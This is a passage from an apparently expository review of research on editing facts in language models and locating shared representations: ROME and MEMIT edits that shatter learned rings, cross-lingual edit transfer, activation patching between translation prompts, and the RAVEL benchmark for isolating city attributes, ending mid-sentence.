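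Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could have chosen a different Bayesian model, and that theirs was given the dependencies between relations, whereas the transformer had to learn them from the text. It would help to check whether the unedited transformer could guess a person's occupation after reading only about their university. If it couldn't, it had not learned a link between the two through which an edit to one could change the other.

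Transformers can learn to update in a roughly Bayesian way from evidence in a prompt. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Gemma 2 9B on a five-round task. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user wanted. A version finetuned to copy an ideal Bayesian's recommendations agreed with the ideal 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a version finetuned on the users' actual choices. The original model was near the chance level of 33%. These models revise an estimate that they form while reading the prompt. Hase and colleagues doubt that a weight edit would trigger a similar process for stored facts, because pretraining on a fixed body of text never requires a model to revise what it has learned.

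### A world made of rings

In the university experiment, edits to one person barely affected answers about anyone else. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the opposite result in a world where the facts are more closely connected.

One artificial world has 2,048 entities, which can be pictured as guests seated around a large table. Eight relations say who sits one, two, three or four places away, clockwise or anticlockwise. The same guests also sit at two other tables, each in a different random order and with its own eight relations. Facts about one table constrain each other, but they don't constrain facts about the other tables. For example, if guest 6 sits one place clockwise from guest 5, and guest 7 sits one place clockwise from guest 6, then guest 7 must sit two places clockwise from guest 5 at that table.

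Nishi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on long chains of these facts, but left some of them out. For example, the training data might include the fact that guest 6 comes after guest 5, but never that guest 5 comes before guest 6. The transformer correctly answered 94% to 99% of questions about the missing facts, depending on the table, and 79% to 94% of questions that combined two relations in a way it hadn't seen. It can't have memorized these answers, so it must have learned something about the seating order.

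The model's activations show what it learned. For a given relation, Nishi and colleagues took the vector that the second attention layer produces for each of the 2,048 guests and projected these vectors into three dimensions with Isomap, a method that tries to preserve distances along a curved surface. The vectors formed a ring, with the guests in the right order. Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model, arranges the months and the days of the week in similar circles.

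To measure how much an edit disturbs this arrangement, they compared the distances between guests before and after:

R = ‖D\* − D‖ / ‖D‖

D is the table of distances between every pair of guests' vectors before the edit, and D\* is the same table after it. The double bars mean squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root. R is zero if no distance changes. It also rises if two guests swap places on an otherwise perfect ring, so a high value alone doesn't prove that the ring has broken.

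They then used ROME to insert false facts. If guest 6 follows guest 5 in the training data, an edit that puts guest 7 after guest 5 has a distance of 1, and an edit that puts guest 8 there has a distance of 2. The table gives averages for edits at each distance. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy on facts from the training data. An "unrelated table" is one whose facts ROME neither edited nor used to limit its side effects.

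| Edit distance | R, edited table | Accuracy lost, edited table | R, unrelated table | Accuracy lost, unrelated table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.5 | 1.84 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 21.93 | 67.0 | 21.89 | 67.0 |
| 3 | 26.22 | 77.1 | 26.52 | 76.1 |
| 4 | 27.90 | 77.9 | 28.68 | 77.9 |

Moving one guest by one place did little harm, but moving a guest by two places made the transformer lose most of the facts it had learned, at all three tables. Even edits that corrected one of the transformer's mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Nishi and colleagues call this "representation shattering". They think an edit that contradicts the ring has to deform it, and that the deformation damages the other facts the ring encodes.

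Even in this world, the edit does not fully determine the correct seating at the edited table. If guest 7 now comes straight after guest 5, guest 6 might swap places with guest 7 or move to the other side of the table. The seating at the unrelated tables should certainly have stayed the same, so changes there are the clearest evidence of damage.

Corrective edits that caused more distortion also reduced accuracy more, and R, the measure of distortion, accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. But the same edit causes both, so the correlation doesn't show that the distortion caused the errors. Nishi and colleagues consider their evidence for a causal link compelling but don't claim to have proved it.

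Their results with other editing methods make the link between distortion and lost accuracy look weaker. At distance 4, PMET, a later relative of ROME, distorted the unrelated table far less than ROME did (6.31 against 28.68), yet accuracy still fell by 53 points. With MEMIT, R at the unrelated table fell slightly between distances 3 and 4, from 8.35 to 7.70, while the accuracy loss grew from 64 to 70 points. A stronger test would be to deform the ring without inserting a false fact and check whether the same errors appear.

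### Why one edit stopped short and the other spread

Changing Coates's university in the model should have changed her likely occupation but didn't, so the university facts were isolated. Changing Guest 5's neighbour made the model's answers about two unrelated tables wrong. These errors aren't propagation and don't show that the seating facts were connected, because nothing about those tables follows from the edit.

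A more likely cause is lack of space. With only 24 numbers at each position to represent 2,048 guests, the ring transformer almost certainly gives many guests overlapping keys, so a ROME edit to one guest disturbs others. The university transformer has 512 numbers at each position.

The two training sets also favoured different kinds of learning. Hase and colleagues trained their transformer on direct statements of almost everything they later asked it, so memorising was enough. Learning the pattern helped with the seating data, which left out many facts but followed a strict pattern. The studies also used different editing methods, and neither shows how its edits would have affected the other's transformer.

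### From small models to large ones

Nishi and colleagues repeated their test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the months of the year. The correct completion of "January is followed eight months later by the month of" is September, and they used MEMIT to make the answer one, two or three months too early. They did this for every month and for gaps of eight, nine and ten months, for a total of 36 edits. The larger the error they inserted, the more the circle of months broke up and the worse the model did on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The circle also broke up in Mamba 2.8B, which has a different architecture. But Llama's test scores declined gradually, and it took 36 edits to produce the damage that a single edit did to the ring transformer.

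Nishi and colleagues also used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it placed Paris in Spain, which is close to France in the model's internal map, and then in the United Kingdom, which is further away. Both edits pulled the vectors for cities and countries closer together, and the move to the United Kingdom distorted them more. For 25 European cities, a move to the most distant of the countries they considered produced on average 15% more distortion than a move to the nearest. The difference was much larger in the ring world, where going from distance 1 to distance 4 multiplied the distortion by 15. They describe the GPT-2 XL results as preliminary.

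Wide damage does occur in larger models. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* covers four models with 2 to 31 billion weights, finetuned on false facts such as Lyon being the capital of France. After finetuning, the models gave wrong answers for about 36% of the connected facts they had previously answered correctly, pooled across all four. They were most likely to get a fact wrong when its answer was a well-connected entity, such as a famous country.

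The damage varied greatly with the edits. Among questions that shared no entities with the edits, the 31-billion-weight model wrongly answered 76.5% of those it had previously got right after 100 edits from CounterFact, and 9.3% after 100 edits from MQuAKE. Size alone doesn't protect a model, but these results don't support a general rule that one false fact damages everything else a model knows.

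*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests why small edits can do so much harm. A model's activations vary a great deal along some directions and very little along others. The relative change along a direction is the size of the change divided by the typical size of the activations there, so a change of a given size is relatively much larger where activations vary little. In Llama 3.1 8B, the typical size is more than a million times smaller along the directions with the least variation than along those with the most. This difference doesn't show that the low-variation directions matter for the model's answers, although larger relative changes did tend to go with worse results for several editing methods.

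The number of edits mattered more in these models than in the ring world. In a reasoning model with 8 billion weights, ten ROME edits lowered average accuracy on reasoning tests by 2.7 points, while 100 edits lowered it to nearly zero. With AlphaEdit, accuracy hardly changed even after 100 edits.

AlphaEdit did much worse at carrying its edits over to related questions. When Ren and colleagues used it to apply a whole dataset of edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the model gave the new answer for 69.5% of the edited facts. It answered only 8.6% of the questions that depend on those facts correctly, including reversed questions and ones that use another name for the subject.

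## Recognising the same concept in another language or question format

An edit that places Paris in Italy should still hold when someone asks about Paris in Russian or in a multiple-choice test, because the question is about the same city. Such questions test whether a model recognises the same thing in different inputs, which questions about a chain of facts do not. Thibodeau tested this with a single word by editing "cheese" in GPT-2 and then asking the model about "fromage".

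### Editing a fact in one language and asking in another

In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2025, first posted in 2024) ran such a test on a large scale. Their dataset, CLIKE, has about 35,000 facts from Wikidata, written as unfinished sentences such as "The birth city of Bach is". It covers 13 languages: English, French, Italian, Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Hindi, Bengali, Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic. They tested four models with about 7 billion weights each. BLOOM is multilingual, Qwen is built for Chinese and English, and Mistral and Llama 2 are mainly English models.

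For each language, they picked 500 facts that a model knew and edited each one to a false answer of the same type. They used MEMIT, ROME and finetuning, and since the three methods gave similar results (a correlation of 0.87), they mostly report MEMIT. They then compared two measures for each pair of languages A and B:

consistency = facts the unedited model knows in both A and B / facts it knows in A

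transfer = edits made in A that also produce the new answer in B / edits that succeed in A

The table shows how many languages were involved on average. Both counts include the starting language, so 1 is the lowest possible value.

| Model | Languages in which it knew a fact | Languages in which an edit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.77 | 1.96 |
| BLOOM | 2.57 | 1.53 |
| Llama 2 | 2.55 | 1.58 |
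| Qwen | 1.91 | 1.54 |

In three of the four models, an edit transferred to an average of only about 0.5 other languages. Most of the transfer was between languages with the same script. Between these languages, Mistral averaged 54.7% consistency and 37.6% transfer. Between languages with different scripts, BLOOM did best, with 36% consistency but only 8.4% transfer. Higher consistency sometimes came with lower transfer. The models' answers were more consistent between Cyrillic and Latin-script languages than among the Cyrillic languages, but edits transferred better among the Cyrillic ones.

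A model can give the same answer in two languages without any internal connection between them, because texts in both languages describe the same world. If the training text says in both English and Hebrew that Messi plays football, the model can learn the fact separately in each language. A fact that a mainly English model has learned in Russian is probably well known, so the English text is likely to contain it too. Of the facts the models recalled in Cyrillic-script languages, they also recalled 40% to 60% in Latin-script languages. In the other direction, the figure was only 10% to 20%. Editing a fact in the model distinguishes a shared fact from separately learned copies, because hardly any training text in any language contains the new answer. If the model gives the new answer in Hebrew after an edit in English, something inside it must connect the two languages.

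Even without edits, there were signs that the models store facts separately for different languages. The four models correctly answered 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in the average one. Spelling may explain some of this gap, since a model can store Bach's birthplace and still be unable to write the town's name in Bengali.

Spelling also complicates the transfer scores. English and French both write "Rome", so an edit that only makes those letters more probable after the tower's name will pass in both languages but fail in Russian, where the answer is "Рим". People's names often look the same in every Latin-script language, which gives them similar keys. Ifergan and colleagues suspect that tokenisation explains much of the grouping by script. High transfer between English and French is therefore rather weak evidence of a shared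 concept, and transfer to a different script, such as BLOOM's 28% from Italian to Hindi, is stronger evidence.

### Why an English edit barely reaches Hindi

Low transfer has its own ambiguity, because the fault may lie with the editing method. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, used ROME's formula to find out where an edit gets lost. Let k₁ be the key for a subject in English and k₂ its key in Hindi. If the English edit changes the layer's output by r₁ for k₁, then it changes the output for k₂ by αr₁, where

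α = (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₂ / (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁

An α of 1 means the whole edit transfers, and 0 means none of it does. In layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, α was 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu.

A second obstacle is that even an English edit that carried over to Hindi in full would push the output in largely the wrong direction. Let r₂ be the change that ROME would make if someone edited the same fact directly in Hindi. The part of r₂ at right angles to r₁ was about 0.9 times as long as r₁. *CLM-Bench* (2026) similarly reports that the edit direction for one language has almost no projection onto the other's.

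To see which obstacle matters more, Verma and colleagues finetuned the model to make its internal states for the same subject more alike across languages. "Success" below means the new answer was more probable than the old one after a ROME edit in English.

| Language of the question | α before | α after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 | 0.86 | 72.6% | 61.2% |
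| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.58 | 33.6% | 39.5% |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.62 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.52 | 46.7% | 59.2% |

Much more of the edit now transferred, but the success rate rose clearly only in Urdu and Chinese and fell in German. These success rates are hard to interpret because ROME at this layer succeeded on only 50.8% of the English questions. Also, if only 3% of an edit transfers to Hindi, a success rate of about 50% there probably means that the model often preferred the false answer before the edit. AlphaEdit's results are clearer, with success rates of 97.0% in English, 89.6% in German and 54% to 59% in the other three languages.

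The vectors r₁ and r₂ may differ because they have to produce different words, one in Hindi and one in English, rather than because the model stores the fact twice. Verma and colleagues say their results don't rule out shared multilingual representations.

### Moving a concept from one translation prompt to another

Researchers can look for a shared representation without changing the model's weights. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024, published at the ACL conference in 2025), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues copied activations between prompts that each give five examples and then a word to translate. One prompt might ask Llama 2 7B to translate the German for "book" into Italian, and another to translate the French for "lemon" into Chinese.

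In their first experiment, they took the residual stream vector at the end of the book prompt, after a given layer, and put it in the same place in the lemon prompt. What the model then wrote depended on the layer:

- **Layers 0 to 11:** "lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had happened
- **Layers 12 to 16:** "lemon" in Italian
- **Later layers:** "book" in Italian

So in the middle layers the copied vector already carried the output language but not yet the word to translate, which let Dumas and colleagues change the language and keep the concept. To change the concept and keep the language, they copied the vectors at the last token of the word to translate, from a chosen layer upwards. When that layer was anywhere in the first half of the network, the model wrote "book" in Chinese.

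These results suggest that the model handles concept and output language separately, but they leave two possibilities open. The model may turn the German word into a representation of books in general, which it can then express in any language. Or it may form a representation that combines the concept with German, and translate that into Chinese using a mechanism specific to German and Chinese. With ten languages, the first design needs ten mechanisms, one for each output language, while the second needs ninety, one for each ordered pair of languages.

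Averaging can help to tell these apart. Suppose the vector for a word is the sum of a concept part and a language part, z = c + l. The average over k input languages is then

c + (l₁ + l₂ + … + lₖ) / k

If a model represents concept and language separately, averaging its representations of "book, in German", "book, in Russian" and so on preserves the concept and blurs the languages into something unspecific. If the two can't be separated, the average may not represent anything, and no route specific to one language pair should be able to use it properly.

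Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept over five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages, and inserted the result into a prompt for translating from French to Chinese. This made the right Chinese word more probable than inserting the vector from the German prompt alone. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages didn't help, so the gain didn't come simply from smoothing out noise. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 7B could also define the concept from an averaged vector about as well as from the word itself.

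This is good evidence for a shared representation, with two reservations. First, if the five averaged representations are separate directions, the average contains a weakened copy of each, and their separate effects might combine to produce the same Chinese word. That explanation seems less natural, but the experiment doesn't exclude it. Second, Chinese was one of the five input languages, so the average included a vector for the word that the model had to write.

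Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided the second problem by excluding English and both languages of the target prompt from the average. They used 398 nouns with human translations and counted a translation as right only if the whole word matched. They tested 26 snapshots taken during the training of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights. From early in training, an averaged vector worked at least as well as asking the model directly for the translation for most language pairs.

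But some of the improvement came from avoiding ambiguous words rather than from better translation. The French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". When EuroLLM translated it directly, it wrote "avocado" where the dataset expected "attorney". With the averaged vector it wrote "attorney", because the vector came from languages in which the two words differ. Similarly, the model copied the French *tour* into English unchanged, but wrote "tower" when it received the average. The comparison is a little unfair, since only direct translation has to deal with the ambiguous word. Still, it suggests that the average represents a word's meaning more than its spelling. Averaging did less well with rare words, and for the rarest it made translations from French and Spanish into English worse.

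Models can share a concept across languages even if edits stay largely in one, because the two experiments test different things. Translation requires the model only to recognise that *livre* and *Buch* mean the same thing, whereas an edit to Paris changes a fact that the model recalls when it reads the name. A model might recall the country of Paris from a state that still depends on the spelling, and reach the shared concept by another path or in another layer. Common nouns may also be easier than the people and places in CLIKE. Neither experiment shows that the model attaches its facts about Paris to the representation it uses to translate the name.

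### Exchanging features between languages

Two languages may also use the same features in different ways. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They studied five models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights and kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages.

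To find features, they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each vector used 128 entries from a dictionary of 8,192 to 12,288. For the same problem in two languages, they counted how many of the 128 features were active in both. They then set the shared features in one language to their values in the other and checked whether this changed the model's most probable next token at the end of its reasoning.

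The amount of overlap varied widely between models. The languages shared 87% to 96% of their active features in Gemma 3 4B, depending on the layer, but only 4% to 6% in Llama 3.2 3B. In the two Qwen models, the overlap rose from 11–16% in the earliest layers tested to more than half in the last. Yet swapping values changed Gemma's next token in 18% to 63% of cases, compared with 9% to 18% in Llama.

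Part of the reason is that a swap in Gemma replaces far more features. Bogdanov and Huang corrected for this by dividing the shift in the model's next-token probabilities by the number of features swapped. Gemma and Llama then scored about the same on average, so Gemma's shared features were no more interchangeable than the few in Llama. This may be because many of Gemma's shared features are probably active for any maths problem. In the layer of Gemma that Bogdanov and Huang checked, swapping in values from a different maths problem caused slightly less disruption than using values from the same problem in another language. The most widely shared features across the models included ones for the end of a sentence and for the phrase that introduces an answer.

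Two languages may still share features even if a swap between them is disruptive. The researchers lined up the texts by counting tokens back from the end of the reasoning, and the German and Chinese solutions may have been at different steps at the same distance from the end. In that case, even a fully shared feature should have different values in the two texts.

They also trained a second type of autoencoder, with an added objective that rewards similar features for the same problem in every language. This autoencoder made the languages look more alike in nearly every layer of every model. But the swaps became less disruptive per feature in all 25 Qwen layers, in 14 of the 37 layers of Llama and Phi-3 mini, and in none of Gemma's 16, so similarity alone is a poor guide to whether one language's features can replace another's. The language models hadn't changed, which means that how similar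 two languages appear depends partly on the autoencoder.

### The same task as an open question and as multiple choice

Changing the question format poses the same problem within one language. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (ICLR 2026), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson studied relations between words instead of single concepts. The seven relations included opposites, synonyms, causes and plurals. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation, such as "hot" and "cold", and the model had to apply the relation to a new word. The prompts were open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, or multiple-choice questions in English. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each in a small version (7 or 8 billion weights) and a large one (70 or 72 billion).

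Attention consists of many heads, which work side by side. Opiełka and colleagues ranked the heads in two ways:

- **By effect.** They scrambled the examples in a prompt, so that "house" went with "cold", and the model could no longer tell what the task was. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The sum of the outputs of the top few heads is a function vector.
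- **By stability.** They compared a head's outputs on every pair of prompts, and gave it a high score if its outputs were more alike when two prompts illustrated the same relation, whatever the format. The sum of the outputs of the top few heads on this ranking is a concept vector.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open and multiple-choice questions. Within one question type, they were nearly identical in Llama 3.1 70B, with an average cosine of 0.90 even though the prompts covered all seven relations. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose the heads used to build them for their stability. That selection did not guarantee that the head rankings for function vectors and concept vectors would overlap so little. No head was in the top five of both rankings in any of the four models, and the top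 twenty lists shared at most four heads.

Opiełka and colleagues then added the vectors to a running model. They wrote prompts with three examples of opposites, followed by two translations from English to French and then a word such as "salty". Llama 3.1 70B normally continued with the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The next table shows which outputs rose most in probability when they added a vector for opposites. The first column gives the prompt format the vector came from, and the changes are in percentage points.

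| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions, French | start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model begin an answer like "(a)", so it carried the format as well as the relation. The concept vector had much the same effect whichever prompts it came from, but across all relations its effects were usually smaller than those of a function vector in the matching format.

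A concept vector did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. It could strengthen a task that was already present but couldn't start one. When the researchers moved activations from open questions to multiple-choice ones, the heads that stood out were again the ones behind the function vectors, not the stable heads. So the same heads set up the task in both formats, but their outputs differ.

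The concept vectors stay the same across formats but affect the answers only weakly. The function vectors affect them strongly but change with the format, so neither kind is a fully shared representation. Researchers therefore need to test both properties on the same internal state. A pattern for Paris that looks the same in open and multiple-choice questions may have little effect on the answers, and replacing a pattern may change the answers to open questions as intended but fail to do so for multiple-choice ones.

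The split may be less sharp for things than for tasks. In the translation experiments, where the concept was the word to translate rather than the instruction, the averaged vector for "book" did determine what the model wrote. Opiełka and colleagues also searched only for heads that were stable across all seven relations, so they could have missed heads that were stable for just one.

The researchers suggest two explanations for the split. The stable heads may detect which relation a prompt is about and pass this information to the heads that apply the relation, or they may be a backup that plays little part in normal use. The steering results fit the first explanation somewhat better, because they show that later layers can respond to a concept vector. But the researchers chose the strength and layer at which each vector worked best, so the model may use these vectors much less without steering.

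## Changing the country of Paris without changing its continent

A propagation test checks that other answers change along with an edited fact. *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models; Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests nearly the opposite. It checks whether a researcher can change one attribute of a city inside a running model, such as its country, while the continent and language stay the same. RAVEL is a benchmark for interpretability methods rather than models. Each method must find the part of a model's activations that holds one attribute, and the benchmark measures what happens when a researcher swaps that part.

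The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has six attributes: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on the 800 cities and 90 prompt templates that it handled best, so it answered 97.1% of the city questions correctly before any swap.

### Copying part of Tokyo into Paris

The swap is an interchange intervention, which sets part of a model's internal state on one prompt to the value that the same part takes on another prompt. To move Paris to Japan, the steps are:

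1. Run the model on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and record the residual stream vector at the last token of "Tokyo", after a chosen layer. For cities, Huang and colleagues used layer 16 of 32.
2. Run the model on a question about Paris as far as the same layer, and take the vector at the last token of "Paris".
3. Replace the part of this vector that is supposed to hold the country with the same part of Tokyo's vector, and keep the rest.
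4. Let the later layers finish, and read off the answer.
5. Repeat with questions about the continent, the language and the other attributes.

The part to replace is usually a subspace, which means everything that can be built from a few chosen directions. Let the rows of a matrix W be k such directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The component of a vector h inside the subspace is then WᵀWh, and the new vector is

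h_new = h_Paris − WᵀW h_Paris + WᵀW h_Tokyo

In many of the prompts the question comes after the city's name, so the vector probably carries several attributes at once.

Huang and colleagues score a swap in two ways:

- **Cause** is the percentage of questions about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the other city's value. For a country swap, Paris should now be in Japan.
- **Iso**, short for isolation, is the percentage of questions about another attribute for which the answer stays the same, averaged over all the other attributes. Paris should still be in Europe and its people should still speak French.

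The combined score is the average of the two:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

A method that changes nothing gets almost 100% on Iso and almost nothing on Cause, so its combined score is about 50%. Anything near 50% is therefore no achievement. (Anyone looking up results for sparse autoencoders should also check the labels. In the version that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes, "disentangle" is the score for leaving the other attribute alone and "isolation" is the combined one.)

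### Finding the part to swap

The methods differ mainly in how they choose the subspace. The linear probe in this comparison looks for directions whose removal stops a classifier from predicting the attribute. The sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of features without labels, and a classifier then picks the features that best predict the country. Neither method uses swap results to choose the subspace.

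Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with random directions, performs the Paris–Tokyo swap along them, and measures the probability the model now gives to "Japan". Gradient descent adjusts the directions to raise that probability over many pairs of cities, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Differential binary masking, a simpler related method, chooses individual numbers in the vector instead of directions. Huang and colleagues also trained a multi-task version of each method, with a second objective that rewards keeping the city's other attributes, such as its continent, unchanged.

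The table gives results for cities and other entities that were not in the methods' training data. The middle columns show country swaps, and the last column averages over every attribute and all five kinds of entity.

| Method | Country swap: Cause | Country swap: Iso | Disentangle, all entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | – | – | 40.5 |
| Linear probe | 55.8 | 38.2 | 48.8 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 70.0 | 40.4 | 48.6 |
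| Binary mask | 70.6 | 44.8 | 52.2 |
| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 56.5 |
| Multi-task mask | 73.0 | 58.6 | 53.7 |
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 60.1 |

Overall, the probe and the sparse autoencoder did no better than changing nothing. The probe's failure is especially clear for continents. A linear classifier could read the continent of an unseen city from layer 7 with 96% accuracy, but swapping the probe's subspace at layer 16 changed the model's answer about the continent only 21% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different layers, but the gap shows that finding where a probe can read the continent isn't enough to reliably change the model's answer.

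Plain DAS was the best at changing the country but the worst at leaving everything else unchanged. Adding the second objective raised Iso from 30.1% to 82.7% and lowered Cause by 18 points. The degree of isolation therefore depends partly on how strongly the training emphasizes it. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies multi-task DAS to the language of cities in Llama 3.1 8B, using five training pairs about language for each pair about another attribute.

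### Newer results

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included RAVEL in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), keeping only the country, continent and language of cities. Half the test questions are about the swapped attribute and half are about another one, and the score is the percentage of all answers that match the intended answers. The researchers did not test a linear probe.

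Two 2026 papers use the same task. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen et al., 2026) divides the space of activations into thousands of regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation. The method learns the regions without labels and uses labels only to select which pieces to swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) trains a subspace much as DAS does, but uses the model's own probabilities for a list of possible answers as the training target, so it needs no answer key. It also measures the score of a random subspace, which the original benchmark lacked. The table shows each method's score at its best layer.

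| Method | Gemma 2 2B: country | Continent | Language | Llama 3.1 8B: country | Continent | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 51 | 62 | 55 | 51 | 62 | 57 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 56 | 72 | 59 | 57 | 72 | 57 |
| Shafran and colleagues | 60 | 86 | 64 | 63 | 82 | 67 |
| Muratore and Mathis | 60 | 80 | 64 | 63 | 77 | 67 |
| DAS | 67 | 85 | 70 | 64 | 83 | 70 |

These scores are much less impressive when compared with those of the random subspace. It presumably changes almost no answers, which is correct for half the questions, and it scores higher on continent because two cities are often on the same one. To correct for this, we can measure how much of the distance from the random score to 100 a method covers. DAS on Gemma covers 33% for country, 61% for continent and 33% for language. Mueller and colleagues see general evidence that the attributes can be separated,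 but for country DAS covers only a third of the distance.

DAS remains the best method overall. Shafran and colleagues score slightly higher than DAS on Gemma's continents, but they used the validation data and copied the DAS scores from the published benchmark, so this is best treated as a tie. Their Gemma scores hardly changed when they swapped only the centres of regions, so these attributes seem to depend on the broad neighbourhood in which a city's vector lies.

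Muratore and Mathis's method did worse than DAS on all six measures. They attribute this to the model's vague probabilities. On questions about continents, the right answer ranked first on their list only 43.8% of the time. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the only team to enter the part of the contest that included RAVEL made gains with nonlinear methods. Muratore and Mathis avoid such methods because a more flexible mapping makes a successful swap weaker evidence about the model.

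### A Japanese city in Europe

If changing Paris's country from France to Japan works perfectly by RAVEL's standard, the model places Paris in Japan but still in Europe. A test built on the propagation criteria of RippleEdits would count the continent as wrong, since Japan is in Asia.

| Question after the swap | Right answer in RAVEL | Right answer in a propagation test |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is Paris in? | Japan | Japan |
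| Which continent is Paris on? | Europe | Asia |
| What language do people in Paris speak? | French | Open |

Scores for sparse autoencoders follow the same rule. *AdaptiveK* (2025) counts it as an error if changing Paris's country to Japan in the model also changes its language to Japanese.

A lookup table with one row for each city and one column for each attribute would allow a perfect RAVEL score, because a researcher could change the country column and nothing else. If a model instead worked out the continent, language and time zone from the country every time someone asked, changing the country would leave only two of the five other attributes unchanged, latitude and longitude. Iso could then hardly exceed 40%, and the combined score could hardly exceed 70%, however good the method. A model will therefore score lower on RAVEL the more it infers from the country.

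Huang and colleagues note that a city's country entails its continent but not the reverse, that a perfect score may not be possible, and that a failure to separate two attributes is evidence about how the model organises its knowledge. They found country and language hard to separate with all five of the methods they trained on labelled attributes or swaps. They call the resulting changes "seemingly unavoidable ripple effects", whereas Cohen and colleagues use the term "ripple effects" for a success.

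Both standards are reasonable because the two tests have different purposes. RAVEL is for researchers who want precise control over one attribute, whereas a propagation test measures whether a model infers the consequences of a change. The propagation answer is also open to dispute, since Melilla is a Spanish city on the coast of Africa, and Paris would still be in Europe if Japan annexed it. Replacing the concept of France with that of China is a different case, because the capital, language and continent should then all change together.

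### Stored side by side, or one computed from the other?

A high Cause score shows that swapping part of a city's vector is enough to change the model's answer about the country. The Iso score shows how much the model's other answers depend on that part from the chosen layer onwards. Together, the scores show how the later layers use the vector, but they give much less evidence about how the earlier layers put information into it.

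Plain DAS gives some reason to think that other attributes depend on the country. It was trained only to change the target attribute, so its effects on the others were a by-product. Swapping the continent left 67.3% of the other answers intact, while swapping the country left only 30.1%. We would expect this asymmetry if the model worked out the continent from the country. But a subspace that distinguishes 158 countries will also distinguish six continents, even if the model never infers one from the other. The DAS swap may have copied Tokyo's continent along with its country.

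Multi-task DAS points the other way. Suppose that continent, language and time zone all depended on the country after layer 16. The country swap succeeded in 66% of cases, and in those it should have preserved about two of the five other attributes. Even if every failed swap preserved all five, Iso would be roughly

34% + 66% × 2/5 ≈ 61%

with a few points more for cities that share a language or a continent. The measured figure was 82.7%. This average could still hide a continent that always followed the country, but the separate results for each pair of attributes show that it seldom did. By layer 16, then, Llama 2 7B seems able to answer questions about the continent without using the part that multi-task DAS swaps.

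That doesn't show that training stored the two facts separately. The model might recall "France" in layer 5, use it to work out "Europe" in layer 10, and have both in the vector by layer 16. Swapping the country at that point would be too late to change the continent. Huang and colleagues found that Iso for the country rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, which fits this explanation but could also mean that the method finds cleaner directions in later layers. Multi-task DAS also searches for directions that leave the continent alone, so it may have changed the answer about the country through a direction the model doesn't normally use.

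Two concepts with separate directions aren't necessarily independent. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied features for tense, voice, sentiment and subject area in Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. The features acted on separate subspaces, but steering one generally changed several concepts. Tense doesn't imply sentiment, so these changes can't be sensible inferences. If swapping the country of Paris also changes its continent, that might be interference too.

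The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares a language model with a simple causal model that looks up country, continent and language separately, so its scores don't establish whether changing a city's country also changes its continent. A different causal model could derive the continent from the country, and would predict "Asia" for Paris after the swap. But training DAS to match that model wouldn't be a fair test, because DAS could succeed by finding a subspace that holds both attributes and copying both.

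Cities like Melilla offer a way out, because their continent differs from the one their country suggests. Suppose a researcher finds the country subspace using ordinary cities, then copies that part of Melilla's vector into Tokyo's and asks which continent Tokyo is on. There are three informative answers:

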